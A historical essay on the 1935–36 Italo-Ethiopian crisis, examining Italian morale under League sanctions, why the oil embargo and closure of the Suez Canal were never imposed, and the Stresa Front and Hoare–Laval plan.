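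Many accounts claim that the sanctions strengthened Mussolini at home. EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy* states that he used them to rally support for the invasion and to blame the sanctioning countries for economic hardship. He plausibly tried to do this, since the sanctions fitted the regime's wish to make Italy self-sufficient. Montesi's *Il risparmio come strumento educativo e propagandistico nell'Italia dell'autarchia* (2025) examines how the regime used saving as a theme in schools and propaganda.

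It is harder to establish whether Italians were persuaded. Hundreds of thousands of people gave up something personal, which is stronger evidence of support than a cheering crowd. But Italy was a dictatorship where nobody could vote against the war or criticise it in a newspaper, and a woman who kept her ring had to explain her refusal, or her missing steel band, to her neighbours and perhaps to the local party.

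In April 1936 The Economist found Italian Treasury bonds close to their full value, and investors less worried about inflation because the amount of money in circulation had risen only moderately. This suggests that people with savings did not expect the state to collapse. It does not prove that they liked the war, and a law requiring companies to buy state securities helped keep bond prices up.

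In May 1936 The Harvard Crimson's *Italy Takes a Walk* claimed that ordinary Italians had had to tighten their belts, and that the victory songs were growing louder as food became scarcer. This was the opinion of an American student newspaper, so it is weak evidence of Italian morale, but it is a reminder that public enthusiasm and private discontent can coexist.

The sanctions did not create enough opposition at home to make Mussolini stop. It is plausible that they made him more popular than he would otherwise have been, but the evidence for this is largely ceremonies that his own government organised. By May 1936 Italians also had a victory to celebrate, and it is impossible to tell how much of their enthusiasm came from the conquest and how much from anger at the League.

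## Why oil and the Suez Canal were left open to Italy

The Italian army in Ethiopia ran on imported oil, and nearly all its men and supplies came through the Suez Canal, which British troops guarded. League members kept selling Italy oil and left the canal open. They spent four months discussing a ban on oil exports to Italy and came close to imposing one in March 1936. Britain and France had decided before the war began not to close the canal.

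### Proposal IVA

The October list of banned exports to Italy covered iron ore but not steel, coal or oil. On 2 November the Spanish delegate, Cantos, complained to the Committee of Eighteen that banning ore but not steel would put Italian foundry workers out of work and leave the army with all the steel it wanted, according to minutes reprinted by Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs. Robert Coulondre of France replied that steel cost Italy more than ore, so the ban still served a financial purpose.

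Walter Riddell, the Canadian delegate, then proposed adding petroleum, coal, iron and steel to the list in principle. The committee would set a starting date once enough governments had agreed for the ban to work. Coulondre accepted this only as a decision of principle that would not take effect until the necessary non-members joined the ban, and he had "one in particular" in mind. The Soviet, Romanian and Dutch delegates interpreted it the same way. On 6 November the committee adopted the text as Proposal IVA. The ban would begin when "the conditions necessary to render this extension effective" existed, which in practice gave the United States something close to a veto over a League decision.

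Two delegates warned that announcing a ban without imposing it could do harm. Suetens of Belgium thought Italy would use its remaining foreign currency to buy stocks, so the ban would have no effect by the time it began. García Oldini of Chile expected merchants in non-member states to increase their sales to Italy and take over the market. He wanted to know what the non-members intended before deciding anything. Both men were at least partly right, although Italian stockpiling and the rise in American exports had probably begun before the committee met.

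The other delegates were less worried, perhaps because the proposal did not yet require anything of them. Yugoslavia won an exemption for the 1,600 wagons of lignite it sent each year to heat homes near the Italian frontier. When Spain's Salvador de Madariaga objected that the text did not cover toluol, a coal product used in explosives, the Swiss delegate told him they could deal with it later, since the text was only "a contingent statement".

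Riddell soon lost the support of his own government. On 2 December Ernest Lapointe, Canada's acting Secretary of State for External Affairs, announced that Riddell had expressed only his personal opinion. Newspapers had been calling the oil sanction "the Canadian proposal", and Canada's new government did not want it attributed to Canada.

### What American law allowed

The country Coulondre did not name was the United States. In August 1935 Congress had passed a Neutrality Act that required the President to ban exports of "arms, ammunition, and implements of war" to both sides in a foreign war. Roosevelt applied it on 5 October, two days after the invasion and before the League reached its verdict on Italy. He also warned Americans that anyone who did business with either country did so "at their own risk" (ibiblio).

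Oil was not an implement of war under the Act, so Roosevelt could ask American companies not to sell it to Italy but could not stop them. On 15 November his Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, named oil, copper, trucks, tractors and scrap metal as essential war materials. In the US State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State, November 15, 1935* (1935), he complained that exports of these goods for the war had risen considerably, which he called "directly contrary to the policy of this Government". A week later, according to the United Press Association's *American Trade with Italy*, he said the government would keep a list of such goods but would not legally embargo them.

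Hull wanted to limit this trade mainly to keep the United States out of the war. On 9 October he had told his delegation in Geneva that the government was determined not to become involved (US State Department, *The Secretary of State to the United States Delegation at Geneva*, 1935). As a neutral, he could discourage exports to both sides, but he did not want to appear to be carrying out League sanctions.

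The appeal to exporters had a limited effect. Anthony Eden, who had become British Foreign Secretary that month, discussed it on Christmas Eve with the Dominions' High Commissioners in London. According to the Irish High Commissioner's record of the meeting, *Letter from John W. Dulanty to Joseph P. Walshe* (Dulanty, 1935), Eden said that the big American oil companies seemed to be observing strict neutrality. He said that smaller companies, which were harder to control, were certainly supplying Italy and together were selling it a considerable amount.

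Felice Guarneri, the Italian official in charge of foreign trade, was more confident about the big companies. He recalled, in a passage Ristuccia quotes, that all the large oil companies operating in Italy had formally promised to keep supplying the country on normal payment terms even if the League imposed an embargo. Ristuccia suspects that Guarneri was too optimistic about the terms.

In January 1936 Roosevelt asked Congress for the power to limit exports of war materials to normal peacetime levels. This could have satisfied Coulondre's condition. But many senators feared that a President who could choose which goods to restrict might take sides and draw the country into war. On 12 February the Senate Foreign Relations Committee instead extended the existing Act to 1 May 1937, according to British Official Wireless' *America and Oil Sanctions*. Congress added a ban on loans to countries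 at war, but Roosevelt still had no power to limit oil exports.

### How much of Italy's oil was American?

Accounts of the oil sanction give very different figures for America's importance. The League's experts calculated that the United States had supplied 6.6 per cent of Italy's oil between 1931 and 1934. *Collective failure* (Strang, 2024) points out that the United States produced two-thirds of the world's oil and that its shipments to Italy rose fivefold.

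These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The shares in this table are derived from Strang's estimates of Italy's imports in 1935, which appear in *Reassessing the topic of oil sanctions in the Second Italo-Abyssinian War* (Indra, 2024), a Leiden University thesis that also draws on British Cabinet minutes.

| Supplier | January–September 1935 (thousand tons) | Share | October–December 1935 (thousand tons) | Share |
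|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 706.3 | 47% | 389.6 | 44% |
| Soviet Union | 199.7 | 13% | 128.9 | 15% |
| Iran | 187.3 | 12% | 39.0 | 4% |
| Netherlands Antilles | 169.9 | 11% | 112.7 | 13% |
| United States | 95.3 | 6% | 157.1 | 18% |
| All others | 154.2 | 10% | 54.7 | 6% |

In the first nine months of 1935 the United States sent Italy about 10,600 tons of oil a month, and its share of Italy's oil imports was close to the experts' figure for earlier years. In the last three months it sent about five times as much, 52,400 tons a month, and its share rose to 18 per cent. Its share for the whole year was between 10 and 11 per cent.

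The shares are approximate because the estimates for the last quarter rely on tankers seen in Italian ports. The table also totals 2.4 million tons, well short of the League experts' 3.8 million.

Even at the end of the year, League members and their territories supplied most of Italy's oil, with Romania and the Soviet Union alone accounting for almost three-fifths. A League embargo would therefore have forced Italy to find new suppliers for most of its oil. But the experts found that American companies had far more oil available for export than Italy was likely to need, so America's past share understated how much it could supply from outside the League.

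### The fear of a "mad dog act"

In January 1936 an Italian Foreign Office spokesman warned that an oil embargo would "extend sanctions from the economic to the military sphere", according to *The Ambassador in Italy (Long) to the Secretary of State* (Long, 1936). The spokesman also claimed that Italy could meet all its needs with or without an embargo, which makes it harder to see why an embargo would provoke a war.

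British ministers feared that Mussolini might attack the British fleet in the Mediterranean even though Italy would eventually lose, which they called "the mad dog act". According to the Cabinet minutes in Indra, they agreed on 2 December 1935 that such an attack would be close to suicidal. They expected Britain to win but with serious losses, and they thought French military help essential because of gaps in the empire's defences. In February 1936 they still considered defeat by Italy impossible.

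Ministers could expect to win a war with Italy and still want to avoid one, partly because of the fleet's position. In the late summer of 1935 the navy had moved its main Mediterranean force from Malta, which was a short flight from the Italian bombers in Sicily, to Alexandria in Egypt, and had sent reinforcements from home waters. The ships were short of anti-aircraft ammunition, and Alexandria had no dock that could repair a damaged battleship. Replacing a lost battleship would take years, and Britain needed its battleships to deter Japan and, before long, Germany.

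French ports and dockyards could have solved part of this problem, but Britain had trouble finding out what France would do. In January 1936 the United Press Association's *Oil Sanctions* reported that, according to the *Daily Telegraph*'s diplomatic correspondent, the two countries had only "the slenderest working arrangement". Under it, British ships could use French bases, docks and workshops, but the French fleet would not automatically join the fighting, because general mobilisation needed parliament's approval. The French army would act only inside France.

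Eden was more generous about French intentions. He told the High Commissioners that the French government could probably persuade its public to accept military sanctions, but that France would have difficulty carrying them out. All French military plans concerned the German frontier, and France had made "no preparations at all" on the Italian one. Eden may have been too generous, since Strang thinks the French government preferred to keep its informal alliance with Italy.

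Britain did better with the smaller Mediterranean states. In December Greece, Turkey and Yugoslavia assured Eden that they accepted Britain's reading of the Covenant's promise of mutual support, under which League members would support Britain if Italy attacked it. Eden arranged for British naval and military attachés to consult the three countries' armed forces. By early February, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Oil Sanctions* (1936), he could tell the Commons that France, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Spain also shared this reading. These commitments were useful, but only France's fleet could do much to reduce Britain's losses.

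### Three months of postponements

The Committee of Eighteen was supposed to meet in late November to discuss starting the oil sanction. Pierre Laval, the French Prime Minister, asked for a postponement because of a political crisis at home, according to British Official Wireless's *Oil Sanctions*.

On 2 December the British Cabinet decided to join an oil embargo if the other oil-producing League members did too. The government had just won an election on a promise to support the League, and according to the minutes any other course would be "disastrous and indefensible". Ministers were willing to take part in collective action, "provided that action was not going to be futile", but they wanted to try for a negotiated peace first.

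Laval wanted the threat of an oil sanction removed during peace negotiations. Bingham, the American ambassador in London, reported Laval's claim that Mussolini would never negotiate under that threat (*The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*). The French also asked Britain to drop the sanction if Italy accepted the Anglo-French peace plan and Ethiopia rejected it. The British reserved their decision, according to a report in *Documents on Irish Foreign Policy*. When the Committee of Eighteen met on 12 December, Laval and Eden told it about the plan instead of proposing a date for the embargo. The plan collapsed within days, but by then the committee had missed another chance to act.

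Eden told the High Commissioners on 24 December that nobody in Geneva was now keen to do anything about oil. The American position was unclear. The president of Venezuela, another large producer, had just died, and his successor might take a different view. Eden expected the experts to report that oil from outside the League would make the sanction ineffective. He added that the sanction had not been dropped but was "hardly expedient". The South African High Commissioner favoured it, and New Zealand's had instructions from his new Labour government to press for the fullest use of sanctions.

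On 22 January 1936 the Committee of Eighteen asked for a technical study of how effective an oil embargo would be. Ristuccia describes the committee as abandoning Proposal IVA that month, but the resolution setting up the study cites the proposal as its basis. The study gave the committee another reason to wait, though after eleven weeks it was fair to ask whether the plan could work.

### What the oil experts concluded

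The experts came from eleven countries, most of which produced oil or owned tankers, and worked in Geneva from 3 to 12 February. They first estimated how long Italy could last if nobody sold it any oil. Italy was using about 3.5 million tons a year, or a little under 300,000 a month. It had perhaps 750,000 to 850,000 tons in store at the end of January, enough for two and a half to three months. Oil already at sea would last another two weeks, for a total of three to three and a half months.

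The report has seven conclusions. The League's yearbook, which Ristuccia quotes, gives only the first five.

1. If every country joined an embargo, it would take about three to three and a half months to become fully effective.
2. If all members of the Co-ordination Committee joined, the embargo would be effective as long as the United States limited its exports to Italy to their normal level before 1935.
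3. If the committee's members acted alone, they would only make oil harder and more expensive for Italy to buy.
4. The embargo would be stronger if it also covered industrial alcohol and benzol, which could replace some petrol.
5. A ban on carrying oil to Italy would have the same weakness as a ban on selling it. Italy could carry about half of what it needed in its own ships and hire foreign tankers for the rest, with more difficulty and at greater expense.
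6. The most practicable transport ban would stop tankers from going to Italy and prohibit their sale to countries outside the embargo.
7. Governments would need to prevent indirect trade, especially through free ports.

Substitutes were a minor problem for an oil embargo. The experts thought Italy could save about 100,000 tons of petrol a year by using more alcohol and benzol, but most of its oil imports were fuel oil, which was much harder to replace.

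League shipowners could have helped to defeat their own governments' embargo without carrying any oil to Italy. If Italy had to fetch all its oil from the Gulf of Mexico, its own tankers could bring between 1.75 and 2 million tons a year, and it would have to hire about 225,000 gross tons of foreign shipping. American owners had between 300,000 and 500,000 gross tons of tankers outside the American coastal trade, and Germany had another 90,000 that could cross the Atlantic. If those ships went to work for Italy, their owners could replace them by hiring tankers from League countries, including some that the embargo had just left without work.

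The third conclusion did the most to weaken the case for acting without the United States. The experts judged an embargo effective only if it stopped Italy from covering most of its oil needs, and they deliberately ignored its other effects, including financial ones. But the existing sanctions were meant to exhaust Italy's gold, and an embargo that raised the price of oil would have helped to do that. Sir John Cadman, head of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, had already told Eden that Italy's oil supplies were falling short because it lacked cash.

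Most commentators nonetheless concluded that the decision now depended on Washington. According to British Official Wireless, Americans complained that the report "merely passes the buck back to America". The Spectator's *The Oil Sanctions Report* argued instead that League members should act first. They had promised to end all trade with an aggressor, so they could hardly expect Americans, who had promised nothing, to act before them. Some MPs agreed, and one argued in a debate recorded in Hansard that the Americans would co-operate only if the League decided to proceed by itself.

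This argument has some force, because Hull had asked exporters to show restraint and a League embargo would have made it harder for them to ignore him. The *Manchester Guardian*'s Geneva correspondent quoted another reason Washington might discourage the trade. League countries might move their oil orders to Romania and the Soviet Union, and American companies could lose the business permanently. But Roosevelt could not have forced the smaller companies to stop. Eden admitted to the High Commissioners that the effect on the United States was a matter of conjecture.

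### The meeting of 2 March

On 26 February the British Cabinet decided to support an oil sanction anyway. Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin had argued that his position and the government's depended on it, because the public strongly supported the League. Walter Runciman, President of the Board of Trade and the main opponent, told his colleagues that Britain was losing more trade than any other League member and that 30,000 miners would be unemployed by the following week.

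Eden explained the decision to the High Commissioners three days later. According to Dulanty (1936), in *Letter from John W. Dulanty to Joseph P. Walshe*, Eden had gone into the meeting unsure and come out with "no doubts at all". The peace plan had damaged Britain's reputation in America, and ministers hoped that firmness over oil would repair it. They had also believed until recently that Italy could not win the war, but its latest victories had made them much less confident. Mexico and the Soviet Union strongly favoured the sanction, and the Foreign Office expected Romania to agree and ask for compensation later. Eden didn't know what France would do.

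The Cabinet had also secretly decided to move two ships out of the Mediterranean. It probably would not have done this if it had thought an Italian attack likely. Fear of war therefore explains Britain's caution in December much better than it explains what happened in March.

When the Committee of Eighteen met on 2 March, Eden announced that Britain favoured an oil embargo and would join one if the other main suppliers and shippers did. Pierre-Étienne Flandin, the French Foreign Minister, asked the League to make another appeal for peace first, and the committee agreed to wait. This disappointed those who had expected the new French government to be easier to work with than Laval's. Two weeks earlier, the New Zealand Herald's *Oil Sanctions* (1936) had confidently predicted that France would not oppose an embargo.

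Ristuccia blames the failure of Eden's proposal on fierce opposition in both the British and French cabinets, but the British Cabinet had overruled Runciman's objections before Eden left for Geneva. According to Indra, the Cabinet learned in March that it could not count on France, which feared that an embargo would drive Italy out of the League and towards Germany. After German troops entered the Rhineland on 7 March, ministers had a more urgent problem, and by 19 March they had given up on an oil embargo. On 6 April Eden was still telling MPs that the question depended on the peace talks (Hansard, 1936).

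Article 16 gave League members no legal reason to keep selling oil to Italy, and the legal obstacle was in American law. The Cabinet minutes only partly support the military explanation, because ministers feared an attack but were sure they would win and eventually decided to risk the sanction. The minutes support a political explanation much more strongly. Britain and France still wanted Italy as a partner against Germany, so Britain put negotiations first in December and France asked for another delay in March.

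### The canal and the Convention of 1888

Closing the Suez Canal to Italy would not have required help from the United States. Eritrea and Italian Somaliland, Italy's two colonies bordering Ethiopia, were on the far side of the canal. The voyage from Naples to Massawa, Eritrea's main port, was about 2,000 nautical miles through the canal and roughly 10,000 around the southern tip of Africa. Italy had been sending men and equipment since January 1935, and according to Ristuccia its army in East Africa grew to more than half a million soldiers. Supplying that army by the longer route would have required several times as many ships.

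The legal objection to closing the canal was the Convention of Constantinople, which Britain, France, Italy and six other powers signed in 1888. They agreed that the canal would always be "free and open, in time of war as in time of peace" to merchant ships and warships of every country, and that they would never blockade it. Egypt could take measures for its own defence, but these could not prevent free use of the canal. Countries at war had relied on these rules before. A Spanish squadron passed through in 1898 during its war with the United States, and Russian warships did so in 1904 on their way to fight Japan.

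Supporters of closure could answer that the League Covenant overrode this promise. In Article 20, members agreed that the Covenant cancelled any obligations between them that were inconsistent with its terms. The canal company charged Italian ships tolls and provided them with pilots, which was arguably a commercial service that Article 16 prohibited. If free passage for Italian troopships was inconsistent with Article 16, Italy could not rely on the older treaty against other members.

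This argument had several weaknesses. Article 20 applied only between League members. Germany, which had signed the 1888 Convention, formally left the League in October 1935, and Egypt, whose territory the canal crossed, had not yet joined. An Italian ship carrying Italian soldiers to an Italian colony was not trading with any League member, so the duty to cut off trade did not clearly cover it. Stopping the ship looked more like military action, which the Council could recommend but not order.

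Germany's objection would have been fairly weak as long as German ships could still pass, and Egypt could not have resisted a British decision. A government that wanted to close the canal to Italy could therefore have made a respectable legal case, though no court or League body ruled on the question.

### Why closing the canal meant war

An oil sanction would have stopped companies in League countries from selling oil to Italy. To close the canal, Britain would have had to stop Italian ships, including warships and troop transports, and be ready to fire if they refused to turn back. International law traditionally treated a blockade as an act of war, whatever the government imposing it called it.

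Supporters of closing the canal could reply that under Article 16 Italy had already committed an act of war against every other member, even if the resolutions of 1921 had weakened that rule. This argument might have given Britain a legal defence, but it would have made little difference to Mussolini. Closure would have cut the main supply route to his army, which was already in Africa, so he would have had to fight, make peace or let his troops run short of food and ammunition.

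In September 1935, weeks before the invasion, Laval and Samuel Hoare, Eden's predecessor, had immediately agreed not to close the canal, impose a blockade or do anything else that might lead to war, as Laval told the French Chamber of Deputies that December. Mussolini could therefore send more troops through the canal with little fear that Britain would trap them on the other side.

Britain also had its own reasons to keep the canal open to everyone. The canal was the shortest route to India and much of the empire, and British ships used it more than any other country's ships did. If League members could close an international waterway whenever they judged that another state had broken its promises, someone might one day use that precedent against Britain.

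The Cabinet records contain much less evidence about the canal than about oil. Indra found that ministers discussed the canal again when an Ethiopian delegation arrived in London in April 1936. They thought closing it was the only measure that could still make a real difference, but did not consider doing so. Indra's account of the meeting mentions no legal objection. Together with Laval's speech, this suggests that the 1888 Convention gave the two governments a useful argument for a decision they had already made because they did not want to fight Italy.

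## The Stresa Front and the Hoare–Laval plan

Britain and France avoided a fight with Italy partly because they wanted its help against Germany. But the British government had an election to win, and many voters wanted it to support the League. In December 1935 Samuel Hoare, the British Foreign Secretary, and Pierre Laval, the French Prime Minister, proposed ending the war by putting about half of Ethiopia under Italian ownership or influence. The British Cabinet dropped the plan ten days later.

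### Why Italy mattered

In July 1934 Austrian Nazis tried to seize power in Vienna. Mussolini did not want Germany as a neighbour, so he sent four divisions to the Austrian border. If he joined Britain and France, Germany would have to keep part of its army in the south.

Hoare also had to consider the British Empire. *The Story of the Hoare Laval Plan* reproduces his account of Britain's position, written when he took office in June 1935. Hitler was becoming more formidable every day, he wrote, and Britain was too weak to fight Germany and Japan at once. A friendly Italy, in his view, would protect the sea route to the Far East and free the French army from guarding the Italian frontier.

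France moved first, on 7 January 1935, when Laval, then Foreign Minister, signed several agreements with Mussolini in Rome. France gave up some land bordering Italy's colonies in East Africa and the Sahara, and the two governments settled a dispute over Italians living in French Tunisia. They also made a secret agreement on Ethiopia. The historian William Askew published extracts from it in 1953, according to a note in Watt's *Document* (1971), but these did not settle what Laval had promised in private. Mussolini claimed Laval had given him a free hand in Ethiopia, while Laval claimed they had discussed only economic interests. Farrell, in *An Infinite Scorn* (2025), thinks either man could have been lying, or they may have misunderstood each other.

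Italy seems to have wanted an alliance. Its General Staff proposed joint plans with France in case Germany moved against Austria or the Rhineland, and the two countries began to share intelligence. French diplomats were less keen because they worried about offending Yugoslavia and France's other allies in eastern Europe. In February Laval told a military committee that it was important "not to answer Rome's advances too quickly".

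### Silence at Stresa

In March 1935 Germany announced that it was building an air force and bringing back conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles prohibited. The British, French and Italian leaders met at Stresa, in northern Italy, from 11 to 14 April. They reaffirmed the Locarno treaties and Austria's independence, and agreed to oppose further German treaty violations. Newspapers called this the Stresa Front, but it was less solid than it sounded because the British had weakened French and Italian proposals to avoid any promise that might lead to war on the Continent.

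Italian troops were already sailing to East Africa. In late January Mussolini had asked the British government to discuss the two countries' interests in Ethiopia, but had received no reply. Britain brought an expert on Ethiopia to Stresa at Italy's request, but the leaders left the subject out of their official talks. Mussolini apparently took this silence as consent.

The British did warn Mussolini elsewhere. In April and May Sir Robert Vansittart, the most senior official at the Foreign Office, told the Italian ambassador that public opinion would force Britain to support the League against Italy. These warnings were private, so Britain could still back down without embarrassment. Mussolini was making his threats in public, which made it harder for him to back down. In June a British committee concluded that Britain had no vital interests in Ethiopia that would oblige it to resist an Italian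 conquest. Italian intelligence obtained a copy of the report, and Mussolini had good reason to believe it over Vansittart's warnings.

### The Anglo-German Naval Agreement

On 18 June 1935, two months after Stresa, Britain signed a naval agreement with Germany without consulting France or Italy. It allowed Germany to build submarines, which the Treaty of Versailles prohibited, and a surface fleet so large that Farrell doubts Germany could have built it within ten years.

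The British Admiralty had pressed for the Anglo-German Naval Agreement because it was worried about German naval building while Japan was already a threat in the Far East. The concern was reasonable, but the agreement ended Germany's diplomatic isolation. It also made Britain look unreliable, because it helped Germany break a treaty after Britain had promised at Stresa to oppose German treaty-breaking. The French had a further reason for annoyance because the agreement was signed on the 120th anniversary of Waterloo.

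Later that month Anthony Eden, then the minister for League affairs, went to Rome with an offer of concessions in Ethiopia. Vansittart had suggested giving up some British territory as part of the settlement. Mussolini refused, and the two men took a strong dislike to each other.

### The Peace Ballot and the election

On 27 June, while Britain was looking for a bargain with Italy, campaigners published the results of the Peace Ballot, an unofficial referendum organised by the League of Nations Union. More than 11 million people took part. According to Holt's *‘No more Hoares to Paris’*, ten million supported economic sanctions against an aggressor and only 635,000 opposed them. About 6.7 million also supported military action.

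These numbers were hard for a government to ignore, though they did not prove that Britain was ready to fight Italy. The ballot's questions were about aggressors in general, and Holt doubts that many voters would have supported a war with another great power over Ethiopia, or higher taxes to prepare for one. He thinks the public wanted to support the League "without paying the price".

Ministers were more worried about losing votes. Even Vansittart, who wanted to offer Italy concessions, warned in June that the government might fall if the League did. In August Hoare won over senior ministers who had doubts about sanctions by telling the Cabinet that abandoning Britain's League commitments would cause public disquiet.

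On 11 September Hoare told the League Assembly that Britain stood for "steady and collective resistance to all acts of unprovoked aggression". He added that all members would have to share the risks. The speech impressed delegates, who did not know that he and Laval had privately agreed that week to avoid anything that might lead to war.

Stanley Baldwin's government called a general election for 14 November. The first item in the Conservative manifesto described the League as "the keystone of British foreign policy". Foreign policy was not the main issue in the campaign, but ministers knew that firmness towards Italy was popular. A Cabinet committee on defence wanted to say nothing about improving relations with Italy until after the vote. The government won comfortably, and Hoare was in Paris within a month.

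### The plan

Hoare, who was in poor health, stopped in Paris on 7 December on his way to a holiday in Switzerland. The League was due to discuss the oil sanction on 12 December. Maurice Peterson, the Foreign Office's head of Ethiopian affairs, had been negotiating in Paris for about ten days and had reached a deadlock.

Laval had promised that France would support Britain if Italy attacked it, but he admitted that many French people distrusted the British and that his government might not be able to mobilise. According to Dulanty, Peterson later told the Dominions' High Commissioners that the plan's terms were more favourable to Italy than they would have been if Britain had felt surer of French support.

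Italy would have received most of Tigray, the northern province its army had partly occupied, but not the holy city of Aksum. It would also have gained territory in the Ogaden and the Danakil desert, next to its existing colonies. A much larger zone in the south, a little over a third of Ethiopia, would have been open to Italian settlement and economic development. The Emperor would have kept formal sovereignty there under League supervision, but most administrators would have been Italian. Peterson described the zone as mainly desert that Ethiopia had acquired recently and neglected.

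In return, Ethiopia would have received the Eritrean port of Assab and a corridor to it. Italy had offered much the same in 1928, and Ethiopia had found it unsatisfactory, according to Together We Learn's *Anglo-French Diplomacy, and the Initial Italo-Ethiopian Campaign of 1935-6*. *The Times* denounced the plan in an editorial titled "A Corridor for Camels".

League advisers, some of them Italian, would have supervised the rest of the country. *The Ambassador in France (Straus) to the Secretary of State* describes this as practically a mandate, the League's arrangement for governing former German and Ottoman territories.

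An early press report in Papers Past estimated that Italy would gain 150,000 square miles, or almost half of Ethiopia, while Holt writes that the plan put two-thirds of the country under Italian control. These figures make sense only if they include the southern zone, which Italy would not have owned. By either estimate, Italy would have gained more than its army had yet conquered.

Britain and France also disagreed about how to present the terms. The French wanted to send Mussolini a full description and Haile Selassie only a sketch. The British Cabinet insisted that both receive the full text.

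### The leak and the resignations

French newspapers published the plan's main terms almost at once. The British Cabinet approved it on 9 December, and Baldwin had to answer questions about it in the Commons the next day. According to Bingham, Baldwin blamed a leak in France, refused to disclose the details and admitted that he had not personally compared the press reports with the proposals.

Eden defended the talks more effectively. In November the League's Co-ordination Committee had welcomed an Anglo-French search for peace, and he said the government would accept the League's judgement of the result. This was a fair answer to those who objected to negotiating at all, but most critics objected to the terms.

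Bishops condemned the plan, and 59 Conservative MPs signed a motion against it. Duff Cooper, the War Secretary, later wrote that he had never seen such a devastating wave of public opinion. *The Times* wrote that the terms "should never have been put forward" (quoted in Papers Past's *Taken as Dead*), but the *Daily Mail* was delighted with them.

Reactions abroad were little better. Francis Cremins, the Irish representative in Geneva, wrote that the proposals had "few if any friends" there (*Extract from a handwritten letter from Francis T. Cremins*, 1935). According to Michael MacWhite, reporters in Washington heard Roosevelt swear about England (*Letter from Michael MacWhite to Joseph P. Walshe*, 1935). Roosevelt's administration had been discouraging oil sales to Italy, and it now felt that the countries that had drawn it into the dispute had backed out themselves.

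Haile Selassie called the plan a prize for the aggressors. *The Chargé in Ethiopia (Engert) to the Secretary of State* (Engert, 1935) reported on 16 December that the emperor had refused even to discuss it as a basis for negotiations. Two days later Eden told the League Council that Britain could not keep supporting the proposals unless both sides and the League accepted them. The Cabinet gave up the plan that day, Hoare resigned, and Eden soon replaced him.

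Some historians think hostility among MPs influenced Baldwin more than the public outcry did. Holt gives more weight to the outcry, because ministers kept mentioning it in Cabinet and the government's majority was safe. The two influences are hard to separate, since many of those MPs had just campaigned on a promise to support the League.

Laval stayed in office a little longer. According to *Death of the Peace Plan*, an editorial in the American newspaper The Charlotte News, he had less to fear from public idealism than from losing one of his ministers, Édouard Herriot. His government survived a censure vote on 28 December by 296 votes to 276, but fell in January when Herriot and other Radical Party ministers withdrew.

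### The League or Italy?

Eden was the League's leading supporter in the government, while Vansittart and the service chiefs put good relations with Italy first. The Cabinet as a whole tried both to support the League and to stay on good terms with Italy.

| Choice | Likely result for Ethiopia and the League | Likely result for relations with Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Support the League | Ethiopia might survive, and other small states would have more reason to trust the League | Italy might attack the British fleet, and would probably move towards Germany |
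| Keep Italy | Ethiopia would lose much or all of its territory, and League membership would offer little protection | Italy would probably keep opposing Germany in Austria, at least for a while |
| Try both | Ethiopia would lose some territory, but limited sanctions might reduce the loss | Italy would resent the sanctions but might accept a settlement |

Farrell reaches the usual verdict, that Britain and France combined two incompatible policies and failed at both. This fits the outcome, since Italy conquered all of Ethiopia and then aligned itself with Germany anyway.

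Sanctions and negotiation were compatible in principle, since governments often impose sanctions to get a better settlement. On 9 December Vansittart told an American diplomat that the sanctions were hurting Italy and might bring about a settlement that would discourage later aggressors. For that to work, Mussolini had to believe that refusing an offer would make things worse for him. But Laval was trying to remove the threat of an oil sanction, and according to Papers Past's *World Discontent*, he also hoped to lift the existing sanctions.

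The two simpler policies might not have been available either. Britain could not have given Italy a free hand without breaking its government's election promises, and the reaction to the plan suggests what would have followed. Full support for the League would have needed French help, which Laval was reluctant to give. The governments had more freedom in the first half of 1935, before Mussolini had sent most of his army to Africa and before the British election. They could have warned him publicly at Stresa or offered him a limited bargain there, whereas by December any territory they offered would have rewarded him for invading.

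### The case for the plan

The plan's defenders had good reason to worry more about Germany. Sir Eric Phipps, the British ambassador in Berlin, thought Ethiopia was "mere child's play" compared with German rearmament. On 16 December a Foreign Office Under-Secretary told Bingham that he expected Germany to start a European war within a year. Germany did start one, though not until 1939.

The same official made the case for the plan by comparing it with the outcome in Manchuria. He argued that Japan had taken 100 per cent there because no League member was willing to stop it, whereas Italy would get about 50 per cent of Ethiopia because Britain alone had been ready to run risks. He thought the only question was whether this counted as progress.

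A senior British official in Geneva similarly complained to Cremins that the whole procedure against Italy rested on the British navy, which was not ready for an attack in the Mediterranean. Other League members had condemned the plan without offering any ships. This is the best answer to the moral criticism of Hoare, although Britain had not pressed the others very hard to fight.

Some historians have also defended the British government. *Great Britain and the Abyssinian Crisis, 1935-1936* (Smith, 1977) used Cabinet and Foreign Office papers to challenge the view that the government had thrown away the best chance of making the League effective. A. J. P. Taylor called the Hoare–Laval plan perfectly sensible, because it would have ended the war and left Ethiopia with a more workable territory.

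If Italy had respected the terms, Ethiopia would certainly have done better under them than it did five months later. But Italy had already broken the Covenant and its 1928 treaty of friendship with Ethiopia. The plan would have brought Italian settlers into the south and Italian advisers into the rest of the country, and nobody had offered to send troops if Mussolini broke his word again. Haile Selassie's refusal also looked less reckless in December than it does now. His armies were about to launch a counter-offensive that pushed the Italians back in places, and until February British ministers did not think Italy could win.

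### Would Mussolini have accepted?

Among British officials, Vansittart did not know whether the terms would satisfy Mussolini, while Peterson thought Italy would probably accept them and Ethiopia refuse. According to Papers Past, an official spokesman in Rome expected the Italian government to ask for explanations and perhaps raise objections after the Fascist Grand Council discussed the plan.

The plan collapsed before Mussolini gave a formal answer. He would probably have accepted it as a basis for discussion, since Britain and France were ready to postpone the oil sanction in return. It is much less certain that he would have signed a final settlement. He could have kept asking for better terms while his army advanced, and a victory over Ethiopia would have avenged the defeat at Adwa, which a League-supervised settlement zone could not do.

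### Could Italy have remained an ally?

The Italian offers of early 1935 are the best evidence that the Stresa Front could have held. Mussolini had moved troops to protect Austria, and his generals were making plans with the French. Britain and France might have kept him on their side if they had answered those offers quickly and let him have what he wanted in Africa.

But Mussolini also wanted more territory around the Mediterranean, where Britain and France had most to lose. Eden left their June meeting convinced that Fascist Italy would eventually join Germany. He disliked Mussolini, so he was not a neutral judge, but a partner with those ambitions would probably have kept demanding more.

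The war itself also made Italy less useful as an ally. Some British officials feared that a campaign in Ethiopia would weaken Italy and leave Austria more exposed. This would have been true even without sanctions, because an army in East Africa could not guard the Alps. On 6 January 1936, less than three weeks after Hoare's resignation, Mussolini told the German ambassador that he would not object if Austria became a German satellite, provided it remained formally independent.

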